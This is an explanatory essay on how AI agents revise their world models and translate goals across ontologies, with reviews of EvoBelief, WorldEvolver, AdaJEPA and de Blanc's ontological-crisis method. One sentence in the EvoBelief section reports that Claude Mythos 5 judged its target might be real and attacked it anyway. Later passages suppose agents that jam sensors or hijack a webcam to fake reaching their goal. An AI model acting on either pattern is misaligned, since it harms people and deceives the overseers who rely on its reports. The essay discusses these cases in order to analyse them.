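Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use the same rule in what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She believes 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so the evidence favors carelessness by 3.2 million to 1. But both probabilities are so low that she thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and always come out positive.

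An ordinary Bayesian inspector could not add the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. An open-minded one can, because she has reserved some probability for a catch-all hypothesis and can take the new prior from it. Suppose she decides that contamination should have had a prior of 1%, with the rest divided equally between careless and careful kitchens. After five positive tests, contamination has a probability of about 98%, and a careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

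Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways to handle the catch-all in the meantime. The "vocal" inspector writes an unknown number for its probability and carries this through every calculation. The "silent" inspector leaves it out and states her probabilities on the assumption that one of her formulated hypotheses is true. The silent version is easier to calculate with, but it lets her give a new hypothesis any probability she likes, regardless of the old evidence. They therefore propose a hybrid, in which she stays silent until a new hypothesis arrives and then takes that hypothesis's prior from the catch-all.

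In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can affect the old possibilities unequally. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you. A party would explain what you saw without an affair, so an affair should become less probable relative to friendship.

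The robot has the same problem. After ten trips, the odds under its four-cell models are more than 500 to 1 that over a tenth of its moves fail. If it kept these odds after discovering the five-cell model, it would still attribute readings to failed moves when the new model can explain those readings without any failures.

The robot can avoid this by applying the rule only to complete models that exclude one another. The probabilities of "four cells, with a failure rate of 0.25" and "four cells, with a failure rate of 0.1" can keep their ratio when the robot adds the five-cell model. "Few of my moves fail" is true in some four-cell models and in the five-cell model, so the robot should recalculate that statement's probability from all the models. Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in this limited setting.

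Their other example is harder to handle in this way. You wonder whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and then it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You expect the cinema's simple-minded owner to choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable. The ratio between the probabilities of thriller and comedy has changed, even though you only divided the old possibilities more finely.

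A defender of the rule could answer that the agent first adds the distinction, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and then learns something else that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that there is no independent reason for this second step, because the new distinction is what prompted the inference. Philosophers also disagree about how general the rule is. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction will save a general version of it. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that discovering possibilities always means making finer distinctions, and that ordinary Bayesianism can handle it. For a designer, keeping the ratios is a reasonable default, which the agent should drop if it can explain why the discovery favors one old model over another.

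### Can old evidence support a new model?

The food inspector counted her five test results in favor of a hypothesis that she thought of only after seeing them. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this seems to conflict with Bayes' rule. Once an agent has learned evidence *e*, it gives *e* a probability of 1. For any hypothesis *h* it is considering, P(*e* | *h*) is then also 1, and Bayes' rule gives P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h*), so the evidence can't raise the probability of the hypothesis. But physicists counted Mercury's odd orbit in favor of Einstein's theory, even though astronomers had known about the orbit for decades before he explained it.

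Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that the physicists had learned something new, namely that the theory explained the orbit. According to LessWrong's article on the *problem of old evidence*, a more common answer is to pretend that every hypothesis was present from the beginning. Wenmackers and Romeijn do much the same by assigning the new hypothesis a prior retroactively. The robot can likewise work out what prior it would have given a five-cell corridor before its first trip, then update that prior on each entry in its log, in order.

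This makes it easy to favor a theory that someone has fitted to the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider a source that produces a 1 with a probability of 0.9 and a 0 otherwise. After ten results, typically nine 1s and one 0, someone proposes the hypothesis that exactly this sequence had to occur. This hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1, while the true one gives it only about 0.04. With a prior of just 1 in 200, the fitted hypothesis gets a posterior probability of more than 1 in 10. If people keep proposing such hypotheses, an agent that evaluates them this way may never settle on the truth, even if it has already found it.

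Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy, the agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis gains nothing from the data that inspired it. A five-cell model with a prior of 1 in 200 would still have a probability of 1 in 200 after ten old trips. Each new trip would multiply its odds by at least 4.74, and it would overtake the four-cell models on the fourth new trip. The robot loses a little time but can't favor a model for explaining old trips after the fact. If trips were dangerous or expensive, ignoring ten good records could be a serious drawback.

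### What does an extra cell cost?

An agent can use old data and still guard against made-to-measure theories if it charges each model for its complexity. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures this in bits:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data with its help

The second part is the agent's logarithmic loss, which is about 2.25 bits per trip for the best four-cell model and zero for the five-cell model. We suppose that the extra cell takes 10 bits to describe, and we count only the bits that the models don't share.

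| Trips | Four cells | Five cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| 4 | 9.0 bits | 10 bits |
| 5 | 11.2 bits | 10 bits |
| 10 | 22.5 bits | 10 bits |

The extra cell pays for itself on the fifth trip. (If the four-cell model also has to pay for learning its failure rate, this happens one trip earlier.)

The same method shows the problem with the theory that a particular sequence of ten results had to occur. This theory only records the data, so its length grows as fast as the data. Listing ten zeros and ones takes 10 bits. With the true probabilities, the agent needs only about 4.7 bits to describe the same results, plus a fixed number of bits to state those probabilities. For 100 results, the list takes 100 bits, while the description that uses the probabilities takes about 47 plus the same fixed number.

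The number of bits an extra cell adds to a model depends on the language in which the agent writes its models. If the language has a number for the length of the corridor, changing it from 4 to 5 adds almost nothing. If a fifth cell added 20 bits, the robot would switch to the five-cell model only on the ninth trip. Adding more bits delays the switch, but as long as the trips continue in the same way, the robot will eventually switch for any finite number of added bits.

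Description length does little to distinguish models that predict the same readings, such as the five-cell model and the four-cell corridor with a ridge. If the ridge takes 12 bits to describe, the five-cell model's description stays 2 bits shorter however often the robot crosses, which corresponds to odds of only 4 to 1. The robot still needs a test for which the two models predict different results.

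Programmers can apply the principle without calculating bits. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent instructed to check its program against earlier observations after every change, and to replace special cases with simpler rules as evidence accumulates. Without the second instruction, the agent could pass every check by adding another exception.

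### Testing a model on data it was not built from

A more direct safeguard is to test a new model on data that wasn't used to build it. If the robot has ten trips in its log, it can build a model from the first five and see how well it predicts the other five. This works only if whatever proposed the model has not seen those five trips. If a language model that has read the whole log proposes the new model, there is no held-out data left, so the robot has to write down its predictions and then make new trips to test them.

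Held-out data also become a weaker test as more theories are checked against them. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 theories of a fair coin, each of which predicts the next ten tosses at random. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. An agent that generates thousands of candidate programs therefore needs to test the best one on fresh data.

ARC Prize uses the same safeguard by withholding some of its games from the public. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the others. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a developer who looked only at the public games would have overestimated the model's score on the others.

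New data are most useful if they come from a different situation. More crossings of the corridor would produce data that the five-cell model already explains, while turning around halfway would test something new. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a program can match its entire log and still be wrong about objects the agent has never touched.

### What must the new model keep?

A replacement should still get right what the old model got right, or the agent will exchange one set of mistakes for another. The four-cell model correctly predicted what happens near the left end, and the five-cell model has to predict it too. Einstein's theory gives almost the same orbits as Newton's for the outer planets and differs noticeably for Mercury. If the new model gets something wrong that the old one got right, the agent can keep using the old model for that purpose until it finds something better.

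To make this comparison, the agent needs its original observations. Suppose the robot had logged its third move as "failed to leave the third cell". That entry is an interpretation, and it is false if the corridor has five cells. The robot could not use a log of such entries to calculate what the five-cell model predicts, because they describe events that never happen in that model. It should log "moved right, read 'neither'" and store its interpretation separately.

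The food inspector could make the same mistake. While she trusts her test strips, "five positive tests" and "five infected dishes" seem like the same fact, and she might write down either. Only the first allows for the possibility that the strips were contaminated.

OPINE-World stores the raw grids and can run a rewritten extractor on all of them, so a new idea of what the objects are also applies to old observations. But even a raw record is limited by the choice of sensor. The robot's sensor has only three possible readings, so if the cells had different colors, no later model could recover them from the robot's log. An agent that suspects its ontology is wrong may have to change its sensors as well as its theory.

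Old explanations are also worth keeping. OPINE-World's notes include abandoned theories, the evidence for each hypothesis and unresolved questions. Courtis and colleagues tested versions without such notes on five games and found that they needed more actions and more rewriting for each level they cleared. Without a record of why a rule was there, the language model had to work out the reason again before it could safely change the rule.

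## How well do AI systems with a separate, revisable world model perform?

OPINE-World builds a model of a puzzle game whose rules stay the same throughout. Many agents would have to use one model for months, across many tasks, in an environment that changes without notice. To judge systems meant for such work, Chu and colleagues sort world models into three levels. A predictor forecasts the next state. A simulator chains forecasts into longer sequences that respond sensibly to the agent's actions and obey the rules of the domain. An evolver can also revise its own model when its predictions fail.

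To count as an evolver, a system must meet three conditions. It must trace a failure to a cause, using evidence it can replay. It must keep the correction in a lasting form, such as a rule or a test. It must also check the new version before relying on it, and be able to revert if that version makes something else worse. A language model that notices a mistake and changes course within one conversation doesn't meet the second condition.

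Chu and colleagues found the most complete examples of systems that revise their own world models in automated laboratories, where instruments produce quick, clear results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, ran 353 experiments in 17 days, made 36 of its 57 target compounds, and used the failures to improve its recipes. Social settings are the hardest, because a wrong prediction about a person can have many causes and experiments on people raise ethical problems. Outside automated science, Chu and colleagues found almost no tests of whether a system keeps improving as it revises its model.

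### Does revising a law take symbols?

Many world models in robotics are latent, meaning that a neural network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. Chu and colleagues think that such models are indispensable for prediction and simulation, but that an agent needs symbols, such as equations or rules, to revise the laws in its model. Their example is the step from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity, in which physicists changed the rule for converting measurements between observers who move relative to each other. A physicist can find that rule in a set of equations and replace it. A neural network has comparable assumptions, but they are implicit in its architecture and weights, and retraining may not change them predictably.

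One argument for latent models is that they learn from raw images, while symbolic models need someone to decide what the symbols stand for. The hand-built knowledge bases of early AI also handled uncertainty and exceptions poorly. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a latent model doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, only what matters for future rewards and actions, so a robot can compare many imagined courses of action with little computation.

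*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines this standard precisely. A latent representation is sufficient for control if an agent that sees only the representation can do as well as one that has the full history of observations. Sufficiency is specific to a decision problem, so a representation that is sufficient for carrying boxes may omit the labels a robot would need to sort them later. Latent models can also overfit to the tasks and robot bodies they were trained on, according to the survey.

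The physics example shows that symbols suit human scientists, who have to read and discuss their theories, but it is weaker evidence about what an artificial agent needs.

### How a guess becomes a rule in EvoBelief

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a symbolic system that comes close to meeting all three conditions. A language model with fixed weights proposes actions and predicts their results from general knowledge. A record of the current situation lists the objects, relations and quantities the agent has observed, and the program clears it at the start of each episode (one attempt at one task). A separate store of hypotheses about the environment starts empty and persists across episodes.

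Each hypothesis has the form "if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, Y follows". Alongside it, the store keeps the range of cases that the evidence covers, a recipe for a test, and a ledger of evidence to which the program only ever adds entries. Wang, Yuan and colleagues illustrate the life of a hypothesis with a chemist's agent that has to make a compound, X:

1. The language model predicts that X is stable up to 120 °C. The agent heats X to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed.
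2. The temperature, the heating time or the vessel could be to blame. EvoBelief can keep all three hypotheses, but the event that suggested them doesn't count as enough evidence to use any of them.
3. If the answer would change what the agent does next, EvoBelief can run an experiment. It records each hypothesis's prediction beforehand. A result that all of them predicted favors none, and a test in which the condition didn't actually hold is inconclusive.
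4. A hypothesis needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects, such as two batches of X. At least one supporting case must be independent of any decision that the hypothesis influenced.
5. EvoBelief then commits the hypothesis as a validated rule. Only now can it change a prediction or a plan, for example by making the agent choose a cooler method.
6. If a counterexample turns up, EvoBelief narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, it demotes the rule, which then has no effect on decisions but keeps its ledger and can earn its place back. It retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

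In EvoBelief, ordinary code enforces these steps. The language model that proposes actions never reads the validated rules. The code compares each proposal with the rules and can carry out a different action instead, so a change in the rules can change the action even if the proposal stays the same. This guarantees a link between the agent's model of the world and its actions, which was missing when Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real and attacked anyway.

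### Results in a simulated household

Wang, Yuan and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a control called Frozen WM, which uses the same language model as EvoBelief to propose actions and predict results but doesn't learn rules or run experiments. They tested both on ALFWorld, a household described in text, and ScienceWorld, a text-based school laboratory. In some runs, every agent also had a memory that retrieved up to four relevant events from earlier episodes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

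| Test and language model | EvoBelief, no memory | Control, no memory | EvoBelief, memory | Control, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4 | 42.5 | 68.7 | 57.5 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 55.2 |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 68.9 | 47.8 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 | 58.9 |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. The control tried to cool the mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge, read "Nothing happens", and never recovered. EvoBelief had learned from a loaf of bread and a head of lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge, so it went to the fridge first and finished the task in ten decisions.

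EvoBelief ran no experiments in ALFWorld, so its rules came from its ordinary work on tasks. More than 80% of the decisions it made using a validated rule were in a different type of task from the one where it had validated that rule. Memory helped the control much more than it helped EvoBelief, which suggests that remembered examples can provide some of the same benefit as rules.

The ScienceWorld results provide less evidence about revising a model. In the GPT-5.4 run without memory, validated rules guided only 14 decisions, while the agent spent 424 steps on experiments. Most of the direct help came from what the agent found out during the task.

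### A key that stops working

MiniGrid tests what happens when the world changes without notice. In each episode, the agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the far room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works, the blue one works for the first 20 episodes, and the green one works for the next 20. Two of the three versions of the task have another hidden rule. The table gives the percentage of episodes solved with Haiku 4.5 before and after the working key changed.

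| Version | Additional hidden rule | EvoBelief: before, after | Control: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG-C | The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 61.7, 95.0 | 0, 0 |
| MG-M | The key only unlocks the door; the agent must open it with empty hands | 78.3, 81.7 | 1.7, 0 |
| MG-R | None | 83.3, 78.3 | 48.3, 50.0 |

The control's zeros on MG-C and MG-M exaggerate EvoBelief's general advantage, because the designers built both around a step that a language model wouldn't expect. MG-R is a fairer comparison. EvoBelief spent many of the early episodes learning how the door and the box work, and most of that was still true after the change, so its rise from 61.7% to 95.0% doesn't mean that the change made the task easier.

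The researchers had used these MG-C and MG-M layouts while developing EvoBelief. On new layouts of the two versions, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes and the control solved 1.3%. When the researchers also renamed every color and room, EvoBelief solved 80.8%, so it wasn't relying on the names.

In one run of MG-C, EvoBelief validated the rule that the agent can open the door while holding the blue key. A counterexample in the same episode showed that the rule left out the state of the door, so EvoBelief retired it. In the next episode it validated a better rule, which it used until episode 20. The environment then changed, and the rule failed at the start of episodes 21 and 22. After the second failure, EvoBelief stopped counting evidence from before the change, and in episode 26 it validated a rule for the green key.

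The first replacement was a revision and the second was an update. EvoBelief handled both without being told which was which. It reset the evidence after failures in two separate episodes, a simple policy that suits a sudden, permanent change.

Language models without such a store often miss changes of this kind. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models work out hidden decision rules that changed partway through. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.3, and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Removing the change raised scores by an average of 6.2 points, and giving the models more evidence instead of having them collect it raised scores by 9.4. When asked to describe the rules before and after the change, GPT-6 Sol scored only 47.6% for identifying what had changed.

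### Which parts of EvoBelief matter?

Wang, Yuan and colleagues removed parts of EvoBelief and reran MG-C and MG-M. When they removed either the learned rules or the experiments, it solved 0.4% of episodes, the same as the control.

The other two results support the design less strongly. On another set of layouts, the full system solved 69.6% of episodes, while a version that learned and validated rules but never carried out a planned step still solved 57.1%. In MiniGrid, an experiment can involve picking up a key and opening the door, which also brings the agent closer to the box. Much of EvoBelief's advantage over the control therefore comes from well-chosen experiments and doesn't require the agent to act on a validated plan.

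The last version let a rule guide actions after its first supporting case, without independent confirmation. It solved 68.3% of episodes, about as many as the full system, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues report this as a null result. An action in MiniGrid always has the same effect in the same situation, so a second confirmation adds little. Requiring confirmation should matter more where outcomes depend partly on chance, but this experiment didn't test that.

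### Discovering a law

In Reactor Lab, part of a simulated science benchmark called DiscoveryWorld, a reactor starts only if the agent tunes it to within 2 hertz of a frequency that depends on some property of the crystal inside. The agent has to find out which property matters and the formula that relates it to the frequency.

In one case, EvoBelief ruled out 18 rival laws and concluded that the frequency is about 96 plus 105 times the crystal's temperature. It then predicted 1,966 hertz for a crystal it hadn't tried, and the reactor started at that setting. EvoBelief requires one such successful prediction before it accepts a law.

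With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 easier cases (83.3%) and 7 of 12 harder ones (58.3%), in which the formula has a squared term. Three other agents, including one built for the benchmark, completed no cases, though they earned 65% to 74% of the credit for intermediate steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing beliefs, because EvoBelief also has code that sets up the experiments and fits the formulas. Experiments were clearly necessary, though, because EvoBelief completed no cases when the researchers gave it a law from other cases and let it run no experiments. It could identify which property mattered but not the numbers.

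In a second task, Plant Nutrients, the agent has to discover which soil nutrients make a seed grow. EvoBelief completed 75.0% of the easier cases and 83.3% of the harder ones, compared with 50.0% and 75.0% for the best alternatives. With 12 cases per level, these differences could be chance. Their 95% confidence intervals run from −17 to 67 percentage points for the easier cases and from −17 to 33 for the harder ones. There is stronger evidence that EvoBelief learned more, since it scored 75.0% on questions about the hidden rule in the easier cases, where no other agent scored above 16.7%.

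An earlier version of EvoBelief completed none of six Plant Nutrients cases. One reason was that it retired a correct rule when nothing grew, although there may have been no seed in the soil. Duhem had warned about this mistake of blaming a rule when an unstated assumption failed. EvoBelief could revise its beliefs about plants but not its standard for a counterexample, so the researchers changed the code to count a bare patch against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough.

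### Rules that take effect at once

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, which also learns from failed predictions without changing the language model's weights. It stores past events and retrieves the most similar ones when predicting a result. When a prediction fails, a language model writes a general rule to correct it.

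The rule enters the predictor's context at once, with a score of 1. Later observations raise or lower the score by 1 divided by the number of rules, and WorldEvolver stops using the rule when the score reaches zero. With 50 rules in memory, a false rule would stay in use after 49 contradictions even if no observation supported it. WorldEvolver therefore keeps its corrections but doesn't validate them before use. A separate safeguard hides a prediction from the agent if the language model assigned a low probability to the prediction's wording.

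Using Gemma 4 26B, the system predicted 52.9% of ALFWorld observations word for word, up from 3.6%. Most of the improvement came from the stored events. With only those, it predicted 47.2% of observations, compared with 7.5% with only the rules.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions. With Gemma and a standard agent design, success on ALFWorld rose from 23.9% to 26.1%. With GPT-5.4 mini, WorldEvolver beat the agent without a world model in only two of four settings, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Zhang and colleagues explain that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct.

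*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and questions whether language agents should predict observations at all. Search results and test outputs are hard to predict, and the agent can get the real ones by acting. Sun and colleagues instead trained a model to spot unproductive steps, such as those based on an outdated plan, and rewrite the agent's reasoning and action before it proceeds. This raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. The argument against predicting observations is weaker for actions the agent can't undo, since it would learn the result too late.

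The EvoBelief paper also reports tests of WorldEvolver. With GPT-5.4 and memory, WorldEvolver completed 72.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.9% for EvoBelief, a difference that could be due to chance. It solved no MG-C tasks. In a separate test of predicted changes in ALFWorld, scored from 0 to 1, EvoBelief scored 0.85, the control with no learned rules scored 0.76, and WorldEvolver's rules alone scored 0.69. Unvalidated rules may therefore have made predictions worse, although Zhang and colleagues found a small benefit with their own measure.

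### Adjusting a latent model while it runs

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) adapts a latent world model while the agent is using it. The agent plans by searching for actions whose predicted result resembles an image of the goal. It carries out the first part of the plan, compares the new image with its prediction, and slightly adjusts a few layers of the model to reduce the error. Then it plans again with the adjusted model. The adjustment adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

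In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the unadjusted model reached the goal in 53.3% of episodes. AdaJEPA reached it in 66.0% with its standard settings and in 78.7% when it adjusted an earlier layer. The gains were small when the maze was familiar but its physics had changed. With a lighter agent, for example, success rose from 77.3% to 80.0%, and the error margins were larger than that gain.

AdaJEPA works directly from images, which EvoBelief can't do. But it starts every episode from the same original network, so nothing it learns carries over to the next episode, and it uses each adjustment without checking it first. It also doesn't identify a cause, because a smaller error doesn't show whether the friction, the lighting or the shape of an object was different.

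The researchers also trained a second network to turn AdaJEPA's predictions back into pictures. When the agent pushed a red block, the picture often showed a gray one, as in the training data, and an unfamiliar shape could come out as a familiar one. These errors may come partly from the second network, which had seen only the training data. Still, Wang, Bounou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaJEPA may not fully succeed when a task requires features absent from its training.

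### New rules in an old ontology

Most of EvoBelief's tests avoid two difficulties that a robot would face. The environments are text, so they come already divided into named objects, and most of them involve no chance. Five of the 24 Reactor Lab cases included a noisy measurement, and EvoBelief found no law in any of those five. Its thresholds are counts that the designers set by hand, so if a robot's wheels sometimes slipped, EvoBelief might narrow or retire a true rule about moving. Wang, Yuan and colleagues recognize that environments with chance need statistical tests instead of counts.

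EvoBelief also detected that the key had changed only because the agent tried the old one and failed. Such a failure is harmless in a grid world, but *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that an outdated memory can lead an agent to send a payment to the wrong place. Before such an action, the agent has to decide whether probing the environment is worthwhile.

A deeper limit is that EvoBelief has no general method for adding variables or mechanisms that its model could not already express, which Chu and colleagues consider the hardest kind of growth. For example, it could not split the robot's third cell in two. It can replace a rule about the blue key with one about the green key, because its designers had already given it keys, colors and doors. It can also find new numbers for a formula that relates a crystal's measured properties to a frequency.

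*Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a rulebook in ordinary language, which a language model compiles into code. A revision can introduce new kinds of objects and hidden variables. The system adopts new code only if the code reproduces every past observation exactly and the language model judges it faithful to the rulebook. It cleared all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with 44% of the actions people needed.

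Like OPINE-World's check against its log, exact replay can't choose between rules that fit past observations equally well. If every wall so far has stood in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both pass. Exact replay also works only if the world's rules stay the same. In MiniGrid, the rule for which key works in the first 20 episodes doesn't fit the next 20. Memento 3 would therefore reject the correct new rule unless it also recorded when the old one had stopped being true.

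## What happens to goals written in terms of the old model?

Adopting a new model can leave an agent without a usable goal, even if the model predicts every observation correctly. Suppose a programmer wants the robot to stand at the right end of the corridor and gives it a table that assigns 1 to the fourth cell and 0 to the other three. When the robot adopts the five-cell model, the table has only four values for five cells. If the robot still aims for the fourth cell, it will stop one cell short of the end.

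De Blanc called it an ontological crisis when an agent abandons the ontology in which its goal is defined. His larger example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined and may not appear at all. It may now predict thermometer readings better, but it has no rule for judging how good any state of the new model is.

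A designer could try to prevent the crisis by never letting the agent leave its first ontology. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a hypothetical version of AIXI with this restriction, meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmers know only the physics of 1900, so all its hypotheses describe universes of classical atoms, and it measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, though it is unclear what it would actually do.

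The agent would behave the same way if it believed in quarks but gave every universe made of them the same value. Allowing the agent to consider new ontologies therefore doesn't help unless its goal also makes some states in them better than others.

### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposed translating the goal with a map, φ, from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The map is stochastic, so it can send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states φ sends it to, weighted by their probabilities.

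To choose φ, he also uses a second map that leads back from the old model to the new one. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be an exact inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other:

1. Start with a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this prediction and the new model's own.

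A program does this for every state and action, and again in the opposite direction. It also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict, and then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error, regardless of what the states are named.

De Blanc tried this on the corridor, with moves that never fail. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several solutions that no small change would improve, and the table shows the best of ten runs. The last column shows the same map applied to a goal he didn't consider, "stand in the third cell".

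| Cell in the new model | Old cells, according to φ | Value for "stand at the right end" | Value for "stand in the third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over unchanged, as most people would expect. The map is less accurate in the middle. If the robot moves right from the third cell, the five-cell model puts it in the fourth with certainty. Predicting the same move through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. Some error is unavoidable because two old cells have to represent three new ones.

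A robot told to stand in the third cell would now go to the fourth. That is right if the programmer meant the cell next to the right end, but wrong if they meant the third cell from the left. A different map would give yet another answer. If the robot discovered the fifth cell by splitting its old third cell in two, it already knows that both halves used to be "the third cell" and would value them equally.

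Colthurst (2013) thinks that agents will usually already have a map between the old ontology and the new one, because the evidence for a new ontology tends to show how it relates to the old one. The special theory of relativity, for example, set a limit on velocities and explained how to combine them. Similarly, the philosopher David Lewis argued in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that the laws connecting an old theory to its successor may follow from the new theory, given the definitions of the old terms.

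Colthurst's main objection is that a translated goal can be too coarse. Suppose a robot believes there are ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and assigns each a value equal to its number. Then it discovers that there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. If φ divides by ten and rounds down, positions 90 and 99 have the same value, so the robot has no reason to take the last nine steps. As a commenter pointed out, a stochastic φ can make the average value rise smoothly, but de Blanc's procedure chooses φ for its predictions, so a smooth result would be luck. Colthurst proposes that designers add "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth or simple ways of extending a goal.

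De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover a robot that resolves its uncertainty about the corridor by getting a better sensor.

### Goals about the agent's own observations

An agent whose goal concerns only its sensor readings doesn't need to translate that goal when its model changes. A robot whose goal is to get the reading "right end" as often as possible can keep this goal whether its model divides the corridor into four cells, five or none. AIXI has a goal of this type, since it maximizes the reward signal it receives.

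De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The robot could reach its goal by jamming its sensor so that it always reads "right end". Arbital's diamond maker could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Better models make this problem worse, because an agent that understands its sensor is more likely to find a way to control it.

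### What did the old word refer to?

A goal can also refer to whatever caused the agent's observations. Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds", as long as the agent's models describe causes in a form that a program can search. The agent could then learn that diamonds are made of quarks and keep making them. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the light and the camera, so the agent needs a theory of which one the word "diamond" refers to.

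Philosophers of science need a theory of reference to explain how scientists with different theories can talk about the same thing. Hao describes two simple answers and their problems in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. The first is that a term refers to whatever fits the theory's description, but this makes reference fail too easily. Early physicists believed that an electron always has a definite position and momentum, and since nothing fits that description exactly, their word "electron" would refer to nothing. The second is that a term refers to whatever causes some phenomenon, in which case reference hardly ever fails. "Phlogiston", defined as whatever causes combustion, would refer to oxygen. An agent that used the first answer would keep losing its goals as science advanced, while one that used the second might pursue something its programmers did not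 intend.

Hao's solution combines a causal description with instructions for the experiment. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which candles burned very brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", and his explanation was wrong. But his instructions still produce oxygen, so Hao concludes that Priestley was referring to oxygen. Even with careful instructions, "phlogiston" refers to nothing, because no substance causes combustion by escaping from whatever burns.

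Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, asks which of several causes at different scales a term picks out. Galileo's "heaviness" might be a property of the falling body, a force between the body and the Earth, or the curvature of spacetime. Rivat answers that a term can refer only to things within the range where its theory predicts accurately. Rutherford's "atomic nucleus" therefore refers to a small, dense charge at the center of the atom and not to individual neutrons, which his experiments could not have revealed. Rivat argues that terms chosen in this way tend to survive a change of theory. Hao objects that the phlogiston theory has no range in which it is accurate, yet Priestley successfully referred to oxygen.

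Under Hao's approach, the robot would store the goal of being in a place along with instructions for finding it. The instruction "move right until the sensor reads 'right end'" leads to the correct cell in both models. "The third cell" could come with the instructions "two moves right from the left end" or "one move left from the right end", which lead to the same cell in a four-cell corridor but to different cells in a five-cell one.

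The term "mass" in physics may have the same problem. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the Newtonians' word partially refers to both of the quantities that relativity distinguishes, proper mass and relativistic mass, and does not refer determinately to either. If a programmer never had a reason to distinguish the two versions of "the third cell", there may be no fact about which one the programmer meant.

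### Goals that several models share

People rarely have to translate their goals when theories of physics change. Demski and Garrabrant suggest in their MIRI essay that this is because everything people value is part of high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. A warm room was still warm after physicists replaced classical atoms with quantum fields in their theories. De Blanc's agent might have avoided its crisis if its programmers had defined temperature by what thermometers show and how heat flows. But such an agent needs to know how its high-level and low-level models fit together, and according to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of this. Demski and Garrabrant also leave open what should happen to values if the high-level model itself changes.

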